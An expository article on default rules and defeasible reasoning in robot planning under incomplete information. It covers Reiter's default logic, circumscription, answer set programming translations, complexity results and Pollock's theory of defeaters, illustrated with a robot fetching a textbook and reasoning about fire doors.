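# Default rules and defeasible reasoning in robot planning under incomplete information

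## What a robot planner has to assume

A robot planner is a program that works out, before the robot moves, which actions will achieve a goal. It needs a description of the world, and in an office or a home that description is almost always incomplete. For example, nobody has told the robot which doors are open this afternoon or who borrowed what. One way to act anyway is *defeasible reasoning*, which means drawing conclusions that are reasonable now but that the robot may have to withdraw when it learns more. Programmers usually write such reasoning as *default rules*, statements of what is normally true, which a program applies unless it has information to the contrary. Defeasible reasoning has roots in philosophy and law as well as in artificial intelligence, where problems about planning and action did much to bring it to researchers' attention in the 1970s.

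### States, actions and goals

Suppose a robot works in a university building, and someone in the seminar room asks it to bring a particular textbook. The robot has a floor plan, a camera and a gripper, but no record of where the book is.

For a planner, the situation at any moment is a *state*: the robot is in the seminar room, its gripper is empty, the library door is open. Planning researchers call the properties that can change from one state to the next *fluents*, and the robot's location is one of them. An *action* has *preconditions*, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and *effects*, which hold afterwards. The textbook task needs only these:

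| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Go from room x to room y | The robot is in x; the way to y is open | The robot is in y and no longer in x |
| Pick up the book in room x | The robot and the book are in x; the gripper is empty | The robot holds the book |
| Hand over the book in room x | The robot holds the book; the person is in x | The person has the book; the gripper is empty |

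The *goal* is a condition on the final state, here that the person has the book. A *plan* is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when that action starts and the goal holds at the end. If the book is in the library, the plan has four steps: go to the library, pick up the book, go back, and hand it over. The planner can check that the plan works before the robot moves by applying the effects one action at a time.

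Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described an early planner that represented each state as a collection of logical formulas and searched for a sequence of actions leading to a collection from which a theorem prover could prove the goal. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, had already imagined a "reasoning program" that looks for a strategy it can prove will solve its problem and then executes it. Such a proof guarantees that the plan will work, provided the sentences the program started from are true.

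### Why the proof fails

The robot can pick up the textbook only if they are in the same room, but the planner cannot prove that the textbook is in any particular room.

The plan "go to the room where the book is and pick it up" provably works, but the robot cannot carry it out without knowing which room that is. McCarthy and Hayes met the same difficulty with a combination safe. Dialing the combination opens the safe, but a person who has never learned the combination cannot follow that instruction. They therefore separated the combination from the person's *idea* of the combination, and treated an action as feasible only if it uses the idea. A proof that the safe will open then needs the extra premise that the idea is correct. Similarly, the robot can act only on its own idea of where the book is, so a proof that its plan will work must assume that this idea is correct.

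Even if a librarian supplies the location, the proof still fails, because the robot can't list everything else that could go wrong. McCarthy and Hayes used the example of looking up someone's number and telephoning them, and listed seven ways it could fail: the page is missing from the directory, the caller is blind, somebody has inked out the number, the company misprinted it, the other person got the telephone only recently, the system is out of order, or the other person is suddenly incapacitated. A programmer can add a condition to exclude each one, but "we can think of as many additional difficulties as we wish". For the textbook, the list would start with a locked door, a jammed gripper and a reader who has the book open. Each added precondition also gives the robot something more to prove before it can set off, such as that its gripper will not jam.

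A robot sent to fetch a book cannot list everything that might go wrong. McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), called this the *qualification problem*. It differs from not knowing where the book is, because the robot can learn the location from a catalogue or a look through the door, but no amount of looking will complete the list.

### Closing the world, covering every case, or presuming

A planner can deal with a missing fact by treating whatever its records do not contain as false. People make this *closed-world assumption* when they read an airline timetable. If they find no direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, they conclude that there is none. Reiter (1977) formalized the assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases*. If a program cannot prove a simple positive fact, it takes the negation to be true. His example has four teachers, three students and a record of four pairs showing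 who teaches whom. If a user asks who does *not* teach student B, a program that answers only what it can prove returns nobody, because nothing in the record proves that any teacher does not teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, it returns the two teachers not listed with B. The program also doesn't need to store the eight negative facts, and in most domains negative facts vastly outnumber positive ones.

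As Reiter stressed, the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. A robot with no recorded location for the textbook would conclude that the book is in none of the rooms, and give up. Partial knowledge can be worse, because it can lead to a contradiction. If the robot is told that the book is either in the library or in Professor Lee's office, it cannot prove that the book is in either place, so it assumes that the book is in neither, which contradicts what it was told. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent *Horn* data base, whose statements never assert "either this or that", but a robot searching for things constantly has to work with such statements.

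The opposite policy is to try to assume nothing and plan for every possibility, but proving that such a plan works still requires assumptions. The plan includes observations, and the robot's next action depends on what it sees. McCarthy and Hayes also give the example of a man who walks home by going seventeen blocks south, turning right and walking until the street sign reads Chestnut Street. He doesn't need to know how many blocks the last stretch takes, but the proof that he gets home depends on Chestnut Street being a finite number of blocks away. Likewise, a robot that looks into every room until it sees the book has a provable plan only if the book is in one of those rooms, every door opens and the camera never fails to detect the book.

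Without those conditions, the planner has to consider many more cases. With eight rooms where the book might be and ten doors that might each be open or locked, there are 8 × 2¹⁰, or 8,192, possible starting situations. One more yes-or-no uncertainty, such as the state of the gripper, doubles that number. A good plan handles many of these situations with the same steps, but the planner has to make sure the plan covers them all. The planner can still branch only on mishaps that somebody thought to write down, so the qualification problem remains.

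The policy this field studies is to presume what is normal and stay ready to revise. Textbooks are normally in the library, for example, and doors are normally open in working hours. The robot adopts "the book is in the library" as a *presumption*, a defeasible conclusion that a plan relies on before anyone has checked it, and can then conclude that the four-step plan will work. If the shelf is empty, the robot withdraws the presumption and plans again from what it still believes. In *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, a section of the circumscription paper, McCarthy noted that a program with such a plan may carry it out immediately or first look for facts that would change it. Which is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wasted walk to the library does little harm, so checking the loan records first may not be worth the trouble, but a robot about to throw something away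 should check.

A planner must also record which parts of its plan depend on which presumptions. In *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter described a travel program that presumes its customer starts from Palo Alto, plans the whole trip, and then learns that the customer is in Los Angeles. The program should undo the first leg, and perhaps the last, and keep the rest, which it can't do without such a record.

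Reiter's paper also makes clear that the closed-world assumption follows the same pattern as a default rule, "in the absence of any information to the contrary, assume". The closed-world assumption presumes that everything unrecorded is false, whereas a default rule about textbooks names the particular thing to expect. In *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*, Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues (2015) put expectations of this sort in a separate layer of a robot's knowledge. This commonsense layer sits above facts about particular things and below diagnostic knowledge, and the robot can use a higher layer to modify a lower one.

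### Monotonic and nonmonotonic reasoning

In ordinary mathematical logic, a sentence that follows from a set of premises also follows from every larger set that includes them, so adding premises never forces a conclusion to be withdrawn. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*. McCarthy explains that each step of a proof is a premise, an axiom or a consequence of earlier steps, so every step remains valid when premises are added.

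In classical logic, adding information never invalidates an earlier conclusion, which is useful in mathematics but causes problems for a robot working in a building. Suppose the robot's memory contains "all textbooks are in the library" as an ordinary logical sentence, and the robot then finds a textbook in Professor Lee's office. It can still derive that the book is in the library, which contradicts what it observed. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, including the claim that every plan will succeed.

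Writing the exceptions into the rule does not help, as Reiter showed with the example of birds. If the rule is that all birds fly except penguins, ostriches and so on, a program must prove that Tweety is none of these exceptions before it can conclude that she flies. It cannot prove this if its only information is that she is a bird. A robot would have the same problem with a rule that textbooks are in the library unless they are on loan, misplaced or under repair.

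*Nonmonotonic reasoning* is reasoning in which adding information can remove earlier conclusions. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007) give an example in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*. Professor Jones likes an espresso in the campus café after lunch. It is about one o'clock and you need to see her, so you set off for the café. Then you meet people streaming out of the building because of a fire alarm. You drop the conclusion that she is in the café, although it is still one o'clock and she still likes espresso. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock treats this as the distinguishing mark of defeasible reasoning. According to him, nobody can give up the conclusion of a deductive argument without also giving up a premise, while new information can force a reasoner to give up a defeasible conclusion and keep every premise it came from.

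McCarthy's own example was the old puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat that seats two. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, another section of the circumscription paper, he imagined a solver who proposes walking to a bridge, since the puzzle does not rule one out, and who, when shown the proper solution, objects that the boat might leak. Excluding such possibilities one by one never ends, because the solver can always raise another, such as a helicopter or a sea monster. McCarthy's formal remedy was *circumscription*, which conjectures that the only objects of a given kind are those whose existence follows from the facts. The facts of the puzzle don't imply a bridge or anything wrong with the boat, so circumscription concludes that there is no bridge and that the boat floats. If the sentence "there is a bridge a mile upstream" is added, the first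 conclusion no longer follows. McCarthy wrote that the conventions of puzzles license the conclusion, but that somebody actually sitting on the river bank should treat it as a hypothesis. A robot is always in that person's position, so its planner should treat such conclusions as hypotheses too.

### "Normally" and "with probability 0.9"

In a planner, the default rule "textbooks are normally in the library" behaves differently from the statement "a textbook is in the library with probability 0.9". The planner uses a default conclusion like any other fact until something overturns it, whereas a probability stays attached to the conclusion and carries over into whatever the planner builds on it. If a plan depends on seven independent conditions, each with probability 0.9, it succeeds with probability 0.9⁷, a little under one half. A planner working with default rules would accept all seven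 conditions and treat the plan as sound. McCarthy and Hayes built this into a tentative scheme in 1969, in which anything that follows from several "probably" statements is itself "probably" true, however many there are. This keeps reasoning simple, but it can make a long plan look much safer than it is.

"Normally" does not have to mean "in most cases" either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* notes that "birds fly" could remain true even if a freak accident left only flightless birds alive. Sometimes the reason for a default is the harm a wrong assumption could do. Antoniou, in a tutorial on default reasoning, cites the legal rule that the accused is presumed innocent in the absence of evidence to the contrary. Courts apply this rule whether or not innocence is more likely. Likewise, a laboratory robot might assume that every unlabelled bottle is dangerous,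 though most of the bottles may hold water.

Probabilities can still be the source of a default. Under Pollock's *statistical syllogism*, if things of one kind very probably have some feature, and the object at hand is of that kind, a reasoner may defeasibly conclude that the object has the feature too. The probability justifies the conclusion, but the reasoner then accepts the conclusion without a probability attached.

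McCarthy and Hayes agreed that an intelligent program would eventually need statements about probability, but they objected to attaching a number to every sentence, mainly because the information needed to assign the numbers is not ordinarily available. McCarthy added in 1980 that people think of the normal case first and usually never list the alternatives to which probabilities would be assigned. The objection about missing numbers is now weaker for routine work, since a robot that has fetched several hundred books can count where it found them. It still applies to mishaps nobody has recorded or thought of.

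*Statistical decision methods* assign a probability to each possible state of the world, action result and sensor reading, and a numerical value to each outcome. The planner then chooses the course of action with the best average result. Suppose the textbook is in the library with probability 0.7 and in Professor Lee's office with probability 0.3. The library is ten minutes from the robot, the office is two minutes away, and the walk between them takes ten. Going to the library first takes 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 13 minutes on average to find the book, while going to the office first takes 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9. The robot should therefore try the office first, even though the book is less likely to be there. A planner that simply assumed the book was in the library would go there first.

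Observations change the probabilities by degrees. If the camera has a one in ten chance of missing a book that is in the room, searching the office without finding the book lowers the probability that it is there from 0.3 to about 0.04, rather than to zero, and raises the probability that it is in the library to about 0.96.

The standard model of this kind is the POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process. Saborío Morales and Hertzberg (2017), in *Practical assumptions for planning under uncertainty*, judged the methods for solving such models too complex to be practical for any reasonably large problem. They proposed shrinking the problem by letting the agent make assumptions suited to its context, so the planner again relies on presumptions.

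### Where the idea came from

Aristotle distinguished the exceptionless truths of science from everyday generalizations that hold only "for the most part". The modern term came from law. Around 1949 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that a claim that a contract exists can fail in unusual circumstances even when the standard definition is met, and he called such claims defeasible. Roderick Chisholm applied the term to the theory of knowledge in 1957. He argued that if something looks red to me, I may presume that it is red until I learn, for example, that all the light in the room is red. From 1967 onwards, Pollock developed this into a general theory of reasons and the considerations that defeat them.

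In 1958, John McCarthy presented a proposal for a program with common sense that would decide what to do by deducing that it should perform a certain act. The act would create a new situation, and the program would decide again. Describing this process in logic raises two problems. The *qualification problem* is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to succeed, and the *frame problem* is the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged. In 1972, Erik Sandewall proposed approaching the frame problem with rules of the form "if A, then C, unless B", where "unless B" means that the program cannot infer B. Reiter noticed that programmers were doing something similar in planning programs for toy worlds of blocks. They left out nearly all negative facts and relied on the programming language to treat an unprovable statement as false.

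*A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) set out a logic whose default conclusions are beliefs that later observations may modify or reject, and circumscription appeared in 1980. Pollock remarked that the AI researchers had rediscovered defeasible reasoning without knowing the philosophers' work. He believed that he had worked out the first formal semantics for defeasible reasoning in 1979, but because he knew nothing of AI, he thought nobody would be interested and did not publish it until 1986. He came to see the AI theories as mathematically sophisticated but naive about how people actually reason, though he admitted that his account was "no doubt biased". He built an alternative, OSCAR, a working program for a reasoning agent based largely on his philosophy, and gave it its own planning system.

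## Writing default rules and computing what follows from them

A robot that presumes doors are open needs an exact test for when it may do so. In the default logic of Reiter, a default rule has three parts, written A : B / C. The *prerequisite* A is something the robot must already have derived. The *justification* B only has to be consistent with what the robot believes. If both conditions hold, the robot adds the *consequent* C to its beliefs. The rule about doors becomes

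door(x) : open(x) / open(x)

With this rule, the robot concludes that x is open if it has derived that x is a door and its beliefs do not imply that x is closed. The letter x stands for any object the robot has a name for, so in a building with forty doors this one line abbreviates forty rules.

A *default theory* is a pair (D, W), where W is a set of facts written in ordinary logic and D is a set of default rules. The facts count as certain, so a generalization with exceptions, such as "doors are open", belongs in D.

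A default rule supports fewer conclusions than the logical sentence "if A, then C". Thielscher and Schaub point out in *Default Reasoning by Deductive Planning* that the logical sentence also works in reverse. If every door is open and a thing is shut, it follows that the thing is not a door. A default rule can't be used this way, so a robot that finds d1 shut still believes that d1 is a door. Default rules also don't support reasoning by cases. Suppose one rule places textbooks in the library and another places all other books there. A robot that doesn't know whether a book is a textbook can't derive either rule's prerequisite, so it concludes nothing about where the book is.

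### What counts as an acceptable set of beliefs

Reiter called a set of beliefs that a default theory supports an *extension*. It should contain all of W and everything that follows logically from its own members. It should also contain the consequent of every rule whose prerequisite it contains and whose justification it does not contradict.

Brewka and colleagues use a one-rule theory to show that these requirements are too weak. In a robot version of their example, there are no facts and the only rule is "if it is consistent that the lift works, plan to use the lift". The belief that the lift is broken, together with its logical consequences, meets every requirement, because it contradicts the rule's justification and so the rule never applies. Yet nothing in the theory supports that belief.

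Reiter's remedy was to use a set of beliefs for the consistency test and then check whether the rules rebuild that same set. For any set of sentences S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set that

- contains W,
- contains every logical consequence of its own members, and
- contains C whenever D has a rule A : B / C with A in Γ(S) and ¬B not in S.

A set E is an extension if it is a *fixed point* of Γ, meaning Γ(E) = E. An extension can be found by guessing E, removing every rule whose justification E contradicts, and deriving whatever follows from W with the remaining rules, now treated as plain "from A, infer C". The guess is correct if the result is exactly E. Guessing "the lift is broken" removes the lift rule, but the remaining rules cannot derive that the lift is broken, so the guess fails. Guessing "use the lift" keeps the rule, and the derivation gives the same set again, so this is the only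 extension.

The definition has to refer to the finished set E because a rule that applies early can lose its justification later. Suppose we add the rule "if it is consistent that today is Sunday, conclude that the lift is not working". A program that tested each rule only against its beliefs so far could plan to use the lift, then apply the Sunday rule and still keep the plan. If the program tests each rule against E instead, the only extension contains "the lift is not working" and no plan to use it.

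*A tutorial on default reasoning* (Antoniou, 1998) gives a way to do this bookkeeping by hand. The method applies the rules one at a time and keeps two lists. *In* holds the beliefs so far, and *Out* holds the negation of every justification used. When no further rule applies, *In* is an extension if the lists have nothing in common. Applying the lift rule first puts "the lift is not working" on *Out*. The Sunday rule then puts the same sentence on *In*, so this order does not produce an extension.

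### A door that is normally open and normally closed

Now suppose that doors are normally open, fire doors are normally closed, every fire door is a door, and d1 is a fire door. If "closed" means "not open", the theory is:

- W: fire(d1); for every x, if fire(x) then door(x)
- Open-door rule: door(x) : open(x) / open(x)
- Fire-door rule: fire(x) : ¬open(x) / ¬open(x)

Reiter proved that every extension consists of everything that follows logically from W together with the consequents of some subset of the rules, possibly the empty one. With one door and two rules, there are only four candidates to check.

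| Guess, in addition to W | Rules that survive the consistency test | What they add to W | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both | open(d1) and ¬open(d1) | No |
| open(d1) | Open-door rule | open(d1) | Yes |
| ¬open(d1) | Fire-door rule | ¬open(d1) | Yes |
| open(d1) and ¬open(d1) | Neither | Nothing | No |

The robot thus has two acceptable sets of beliefs, one with d1 open and one with d1 closed, and the theory provides no basis for choosing between them, although a person would immediately say that d1 is closed.

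Adding "every fire door is closed" to W as a fact would produce that answer, but W would become inconsistent as soon as the robot saw a fire door propped open. If the statement stays a default rule, the robot can add open(d1) to W, which blocks the fire-door rule and leaves one sensible extension.

### Repairing the rules

One repair writes the exception into the justification of the open-door rule:

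door(x) : open(x) ∧ ¬fire(x) / open(x)

A rule is *normal* if its justification and consequent are the same, as in both original door rules. It is *seminormal* if its justification is the consequent plus an extra condition, here that x is not a fire door. For d1 the extra condition contradicts W, so the rule cannot apply, and d1 is closed in the only extension. If the robot knows only that d2 is a door, it concludes that d2 is open. It doesn't conclude that d2 is not a fire door, because the rule only requires that condition to be consistent with the robot's beliefs.

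Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, prescribed this rewriting wherever all A's are B's, B's are typically C's and A's typically are not. Their example was that Canadians are typically native English speakers but Quebecois are not. They preferred normal rules where those would do, and most doors are not fire doors, so a programmer can replace the open-door rule with two normal ones:

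door(x) : ¬fire(x) / ¬fire(x)

door(x) ∧ ¬fire(x) : open(x) / open(x)

The result for d1 is the same, but the robot now also believes of every unmarked door that it is not a fire door. That could matter if the robot sometimes wedges doors open.

Chaining default rules can also lead to wrong conclusions. Reiter and Criscuolo observed that high school dropouts are typically adults and adults are typically employed, but it doesn't follow that dropouts are typically employed. In a library, the rules "books returned this morning are normally library books" and "library books are normally on their shelf" together lead to the conclusion that this morning's returns are on the shelf, when they are probably still on a trolley. Adding the same kind of exception to the shelf rule blocks the inference.

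A sensible new default rule can combine with existing rules to produce wrong conclusions, which cannot happen when a true sentence is added to other true sentences in ordinary logic. Reiter and Criscuolo therefore wanted a tool that checks each pair of rules with contradictory consequents. It would first try to prove that no object satisfies both prerequisites. If that failed, it would ask the designer what to conclude about such objects and rewrite the rules to match. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, objected to having to edit a general rule for each exception, and had the program prefer the more specific rule automatically.

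A *priority* leaves both original door rules unchanged and adds that the fire-door rule outranks the open-door rule. Rintanen (1998), in *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics*, analyzed several ways of making this precise. In two of them, one by Gerhard Brewka and one by Franz Baader and Bernhard Hollunder, the program builds the extension in stages. A rule is *active* if its prerequisite follows from the current beliefs, those beliefs do not contradict its justification, and they do not already include its consequent. The program applies an active rule only if no higher-ranked rule is active. For d1, both rules are active at the start. The program applies the fire-door rule and concludes that d1 is closed, so the open-door rule is no longer active. For an ordinary door, only the open-door rule is ever active, so the priority has no effect.

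The two definitions can disagree when a high-ranking rule cannot apply until another rule has established its prerequisite. Suppose the robot presumes that today is a working day and that d3 is a fire door. By one rule, fire doors are closed; by a lower-ranked rule, doors are open on working days. Under Baader and Hollunder's definition, the program makes both presumptions in the first stage, so the fire-door rule takes priority in the second and d3 is closed. Brewka's definition accepts the result of any complete ranking that respects the stated priority. One such ranking puts the presumption about d3 last, after the working-day rule has already led the program to conclude that the door is open, so his definition allows both outcomes. A programmer who relies on priorities for safety needs to know which definition the software follows.

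### Rules that leave no extension

A theory whose only rule is true : p / ¬p ("if p is consistent, conclude ¬p") has no extension. If a set of beliefs lacks ¬p, then p is consistent with it, so the rule applies and the set should have contained ¬p. If the set does contain ¬p, the rule is blocked and nothing supports ¬p. Thielscher and Schaub note that adding such a rule to any theory, with a p that appears nowhere else in it, leaves the theory with no extensions. A mistake in a rule about the coffee machine could therefore leave the robot with no conclusions about doors.

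A set of normal rules always has at least one extension. A program can build one by putting the rules in some order, starting from the known facts W, and repeatedly applying the first rule whose prerequisite follows from what it has so far and whose consequent is new and consistent with it. The justification of a normal rule is the same sentence as its consequent, so checking each new consequent against everything already added also ensures that it doesn't contradict an earlier justification. Every order yields an extension, and every extension comes from some order. Reiter also showed that adding normal rules can enlarge an existing extension but never destroy it, a property called *semi-monotonicity*. Adding a fact, however, can still remove conclusions.

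Seminormal rules lose both guarantees. For example, door 1 might normally be open unless door 2 is, door 2 unless door 3 is, and door 3 unless door 1 is. Each rule is reasonable alone, but every combination of open doors fails the check. If only door 1 is open, the rule for door 2 applies and opens it, which removes the support for door 1. David Etherington found a condition that rules out such circles. In simplified form, if an arrow is drawn from each exception to the conclusion it blocks, no chain of these arrows and ordinary dependencies may lead back to its start. Rintanen calls theories that meet this condition *ordered*, and they always have at least one extension. The repaired fire-door theory is ordered because "fire door" blocks "open" and nothing leads from "open" back to "fire door".

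Even an extension that exists may be wrong. Antoniou reports David Poole's example of a robot with two arms, one of which is broken, though nobody knows which. If each arm has the rule "if it is consistent that the arm is usable and not broken, conclude that it is usable", Reiter's logic yields a single extension in which both arms are usable. This happens because each justification is consistent with the robot's beliefs, and the definition does not require the justifications to be consistent with one another. Torsten Schaub's *constrained default logic* adds that requirement, but it can rule out sensible combinations of conclusions. Antoniou gives the example of a traveller who packs a sweater in case the weather is bad and a swimsuit in case it is good, which is sensible even though the two assumptions contradict each other.

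Standard default logic can handle the example of the two arms. If W contains "arm a or arm b is broken" and "a broken arm is not usable", and the normal default rules are "presume that arm a is usable" and "presume that arm b is usable", then concluding that arm a is usable implies that arm b is broken. The theory therefore has two extensions, each with one usable arm.

### Which conclusions to act on

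When a default theory has several extensions, a conclusion is *credulous* if it belongs to at least one of them and *skeptical* if it belongs to all of them. In the unrepaired fire-door theory, "d1 is open" and "d1 is closed" are both credulous conclusions, and the only skeptical conclusions are those that follow from W.

A robot should normally rely only on skeptical conclusions when a mistake would be serious, since a credulous conclusion may be no better supported than its opposite. For the two arms, the skeptical conclusion is that at least one arm is usable, so the robot has reason to test an arm before lifting something heavy with it. When a mistake would do little harm, the robot can adopt one extension as a hypothesis, for example by walking towards d1 on the chance that it is open. Every assumption in the plan must then come from that extension, because two different extensions of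 a normal theory always contradict each other. A route that relies on one door being open in the first extension and another door being open in the second may be impossible.

Sometimes the extensions represent choices the robot is free to make. Brewka and colleagues mention planning and diagnosis, where each extension can be a separate solution. A robot that needs any one of several routes can then use the first extension it finds.

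A program that tests skeptical conclusions should first check that the theory has an extension. If it has none, a test that only looks for an extension without the statement will accept every statement.

Checking whether something is a credulous conclusion is much like planning. Thielscher and Schaub treat the robot's beliefs as the state and each default rule as an action, with the prerequisite as a precondition and the consequent as an effect. A default proof is then a sequence of actions that leads to beliefs from which the desired conclusion follows. If all the rules are normal, the program only has to consider the rules used in the proof, because semi-monotonicity ensures that the others cannot invalidate it. With arbitrary rules, it has to consider the entire theory. Their method for skeptical conclusions builds on credulous proofs and doesn't require computing every extension in full.

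### From default rules to an answer set program

Few robots run a prover for default logic. Programmers usually write the rules in *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming whose solvers return sets of conclusions called *answer sets*. The fire-door theory, with an ordinary door d2 added, looks like this:

```
fire(d1).   door(d2).
door(X)  :- fire(X).
open(X)  :- door(X), not -open(X).
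-open(X) :- fire(X), not open(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". A minus sign marks something as false, whereas `not` means only that the program cannot derive what follows it. A default rule A : B / C thus becomes "C if A and not -B". To test a guessed answer set, the solver deletes every rule with a `not` that the guess contradicts, removes the remaining `not` conditions, and checks that the program then yields exactly the guess. This is Reiter's fixed-point test in a simpler language. For the program above the solver finds two answer sets:

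```
{fire(d1), door(d1), door(d2), open(d2), open(d1)}
{fire(d1), door(d1), door(d2), open(d2), -open(d1)}
```

The seminormal repair adds `not fire(X)` to the open-door rule, which leaves only the second answer set. Clingo, a widely used solver, can return one answer set, all of them, or just the conclusions they all share, which are the skeptical conclusions.

For priorities, Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues, in *Implementing Belief Change in the Situation Calculus and an Application*, describe a translation that they used for a robot sent to fetch a red cup. They give each default rule three markers. `ok` means that the rule's turn has come, `ap` that the program applied it, and `bl` that something blocked it. A lower-ranked rule gets its `ok` only when the rule above it has an `ap` or a `bl`. Their rules have no prerequisites. The fire-door rule does, so it must also count as blocked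 for a door that is not a fire door:

```
ok(f,X)  :- door(X).
-open(X) :- ok(f,X), fire(X), not open(X).
ap(f,X)  :- ok(f,X), fire(X), not open(X).
bl(f,X)  :- ok(f,X), open(X).
bl(f,X)  :- ok(f,X), not fire(X).
ok(o,X)  :- ap(f,X).
ok(o,X)  :- bl(f,X).
open(X)  :- ok(o,X), door(X), not -open(X).
```

Here `f` stands for the fire-door rule and `o` for the open-door rule. Together with the facts about d1 and d2, this program has one answer set, in which d1 is closed and d2 is open. Door d1 could be open only if the open-door rule were applied before the fire-door rule had finished, and the markers prevent that.

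A rule in an answer set program works in one direction only, so programmers have to be careful when they translate facts. Suppose a book is normally in the library, a book on the reading list is normally on loan, library books are on the shelf, and books on loan are not. In default logic, a book on the reading list gives two extensions. A direct translation into an answer set program has no answer set, because both defaults apply and the program derives that the book is both on the shelf and not on the shelf. If the programmer adds the reversed facts, that a book on the shelf is not on loan and a book missing from the shelf is not in the library, the solver finds two answer sets.

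The self-defeating rule becomes `-p :- not -p`, and a solver finds no answer set for this program. Programmers use the same effect deliberately in *constraints*, which are rules with nothing to the left of the `:-`. A constraint removes every answer set that meets its conditions, so a single line can discard all plans in which the robot enters a room during an exam.

### How hard the computation is

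For sentences without variables, called propositional, Georg Gottlob settled the question in 1992. Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues (2012), in *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic*, restate his results:

| Question | Propositional default logic | Logic programs without "or" in rule heads |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an extension or answer set? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Is this a credulous conclusion? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
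| Is this a skeptical conclusion? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, though finding one may take very long. NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and coNP is the matching class for questions whose "no" answers are quick to check. Default logic is one level higher because even checking a proposed set of rules requires hard tests of logical consistency. Brewka and colleagues stress that searching for the right combination of default rules is a separate difficulty, which would remain even if a program could settle every question of ordinary logic instantly. In a logic program the check is quick and only the search remains, which explains the right-hand column. Allowing "or" in the heads of rules generally raises the complexity back to the higher level.

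The search is large because each unresolved conflict can double the number of extensions. Under the unrepaired rules, a building with twenty fire doors has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, extensions. The problem is harder in full first-order logic, where no algorithm is guaranteed to confirm even the conclusions that do follow. Robot programmers avoid this by giving the program a finite list of named objects, but the solver must then copy each rule for every combination of them. A rule with three variables over 200 objects has eight million copies, unless the programmer limits each variable to objects of the right kind.

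Restricting the language helps only if it can still express what the robot needs. Beyersdorff and colleagues show that theories built with "and" and "or" but without negation always have exactly one extension. But no justification can fail in such a theory, so it cannot express an exception.

A more useful restriction is to rank all the rules. Rintanen proved that if the priorities put every rule in a single order and the underlying logic is easy to compute with, a program can find the preferred extension in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the theory's size. The logic is easy, for example, if the facts are Horn sentences or if no fact involves more than two basic statements. Ranking only some of the rules doesn't bring this speedup and can make reasoning harder. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman found that skeptical reasoning is fast for a very simple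 class of normal rules, where each prerequisite is a single statement and the facts are single statements or their negations. Rintanen's results show that partial priorities make even this class hard. However, a complete ranking forces the programmer to rank rules that have no natural order, and the robot can't tell which parts of the ranking are arbitrary.

A logic program has exactly one answer set, which a solver can find in polynomial time, if the programmer arranges it in layers so that `not` refers only to conclusions of lower layers. The two door rules above break this condition, since each refers to the other's conclusion. Treating what the robot has seen as a separate layer removes the circle:

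```
open(X)  :- seen_open(X).
-open(X) :- seen_closed(X).
-open(X) :- fire(X), not seen_open(X).
open(X)  :- door(X), not -open(X).
```

Here the program first determines the sightings, then which doors are closed, then which are open. A propped-open fire door counts as open once the robot sees it.

These complexity results describe the worst case, and Rintanen noted in 1998 that better solvers had already made some previously impractical problems manageable. For a robot that cannot wait for a complete consistency check, Reiter and Criscuolo proposed a shortcut. To test whether "Tweety flies" is consistent, a program can draw inferences from what it knows about Tweety for a limited number of steps. If it does not derive "Tweety does not fly", it accepts that Tweety flies. It does not have to consider ostriches, penguins or other exceptions, so the work does not grow with the number of exceptions.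 The shortcut can miss a contradiction that takes more steps to derive than the limit allows.

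## Settling conflicts by comparing arguments

In default logic, a designer who wants d1 to count as closed has to edit a rule or add a priority. A second family of formalisms works with individual arguments instead of whole sets of beliefs. The program builds an *argument*, a chain of inferences from known facts to a conclusion, then searches for counterarguments and works out which arguments survive. In the case of d1, one argument is "d1 is a door, so it is open" and the other is "d1 is a fire door, so it is closed". The program settles the conflict by comparing the two to find the better one.

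### Reasons and defeaters

Pollock started from perception. If an object looks red to an agent, the agent has a defeasible reason to believe that it is red, and a robot can treat its camera's colour readings the same way. A *defeater* is a reason that overturns an argument. A *rebutting* defeater supports the opposite conclusion, as when a reliable colleague tells the robot that the cup in front of it is not red. An *undercutting* defeater attacks the link from premise to conclusion. If the robot learns that a red lamp is shining on the cup, it loses its reason to believe that the cup is red but gains no reason to believe that it is another colour, since red cups also look red under a red lamp.

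The difference affects what a robot sent for a red cup should do next. The colleague's remark is a reason to try another cup, while the lamp is a reason to carry this one into daylight and look again. Pollock introduced the distinction in 1970, according to Prakken and Horty in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. AI researchers drew a similar distinction in 1979 but soon dropped it to keep their theories simple.

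A defeater rests on its own argument, which another argument can defeat. In Pollock's example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some are not. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark undercuts Herbert's testimony and so restores the original conclusion, an effect called *reinstatement*.

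If the attacks do not run in a circle, a program can settle every argument by starting from those that nothing attacks. When two reliable witnesses contradict each other, the attacks do run in a circle, because the arguments based on their testimony rebut each other. Pollock considers every way of marking the arguments "defeated" or "undefeated" in which an argument is defeated exactly when it has an undefeated attacker. The agent accepts a conclusion only if some argument for it is undefeated in all of these markings. If the witnesses are equally reliable, there are two markings, one favouring each witness, so the agent believes neither. Pollock calls this *collective defeat*.

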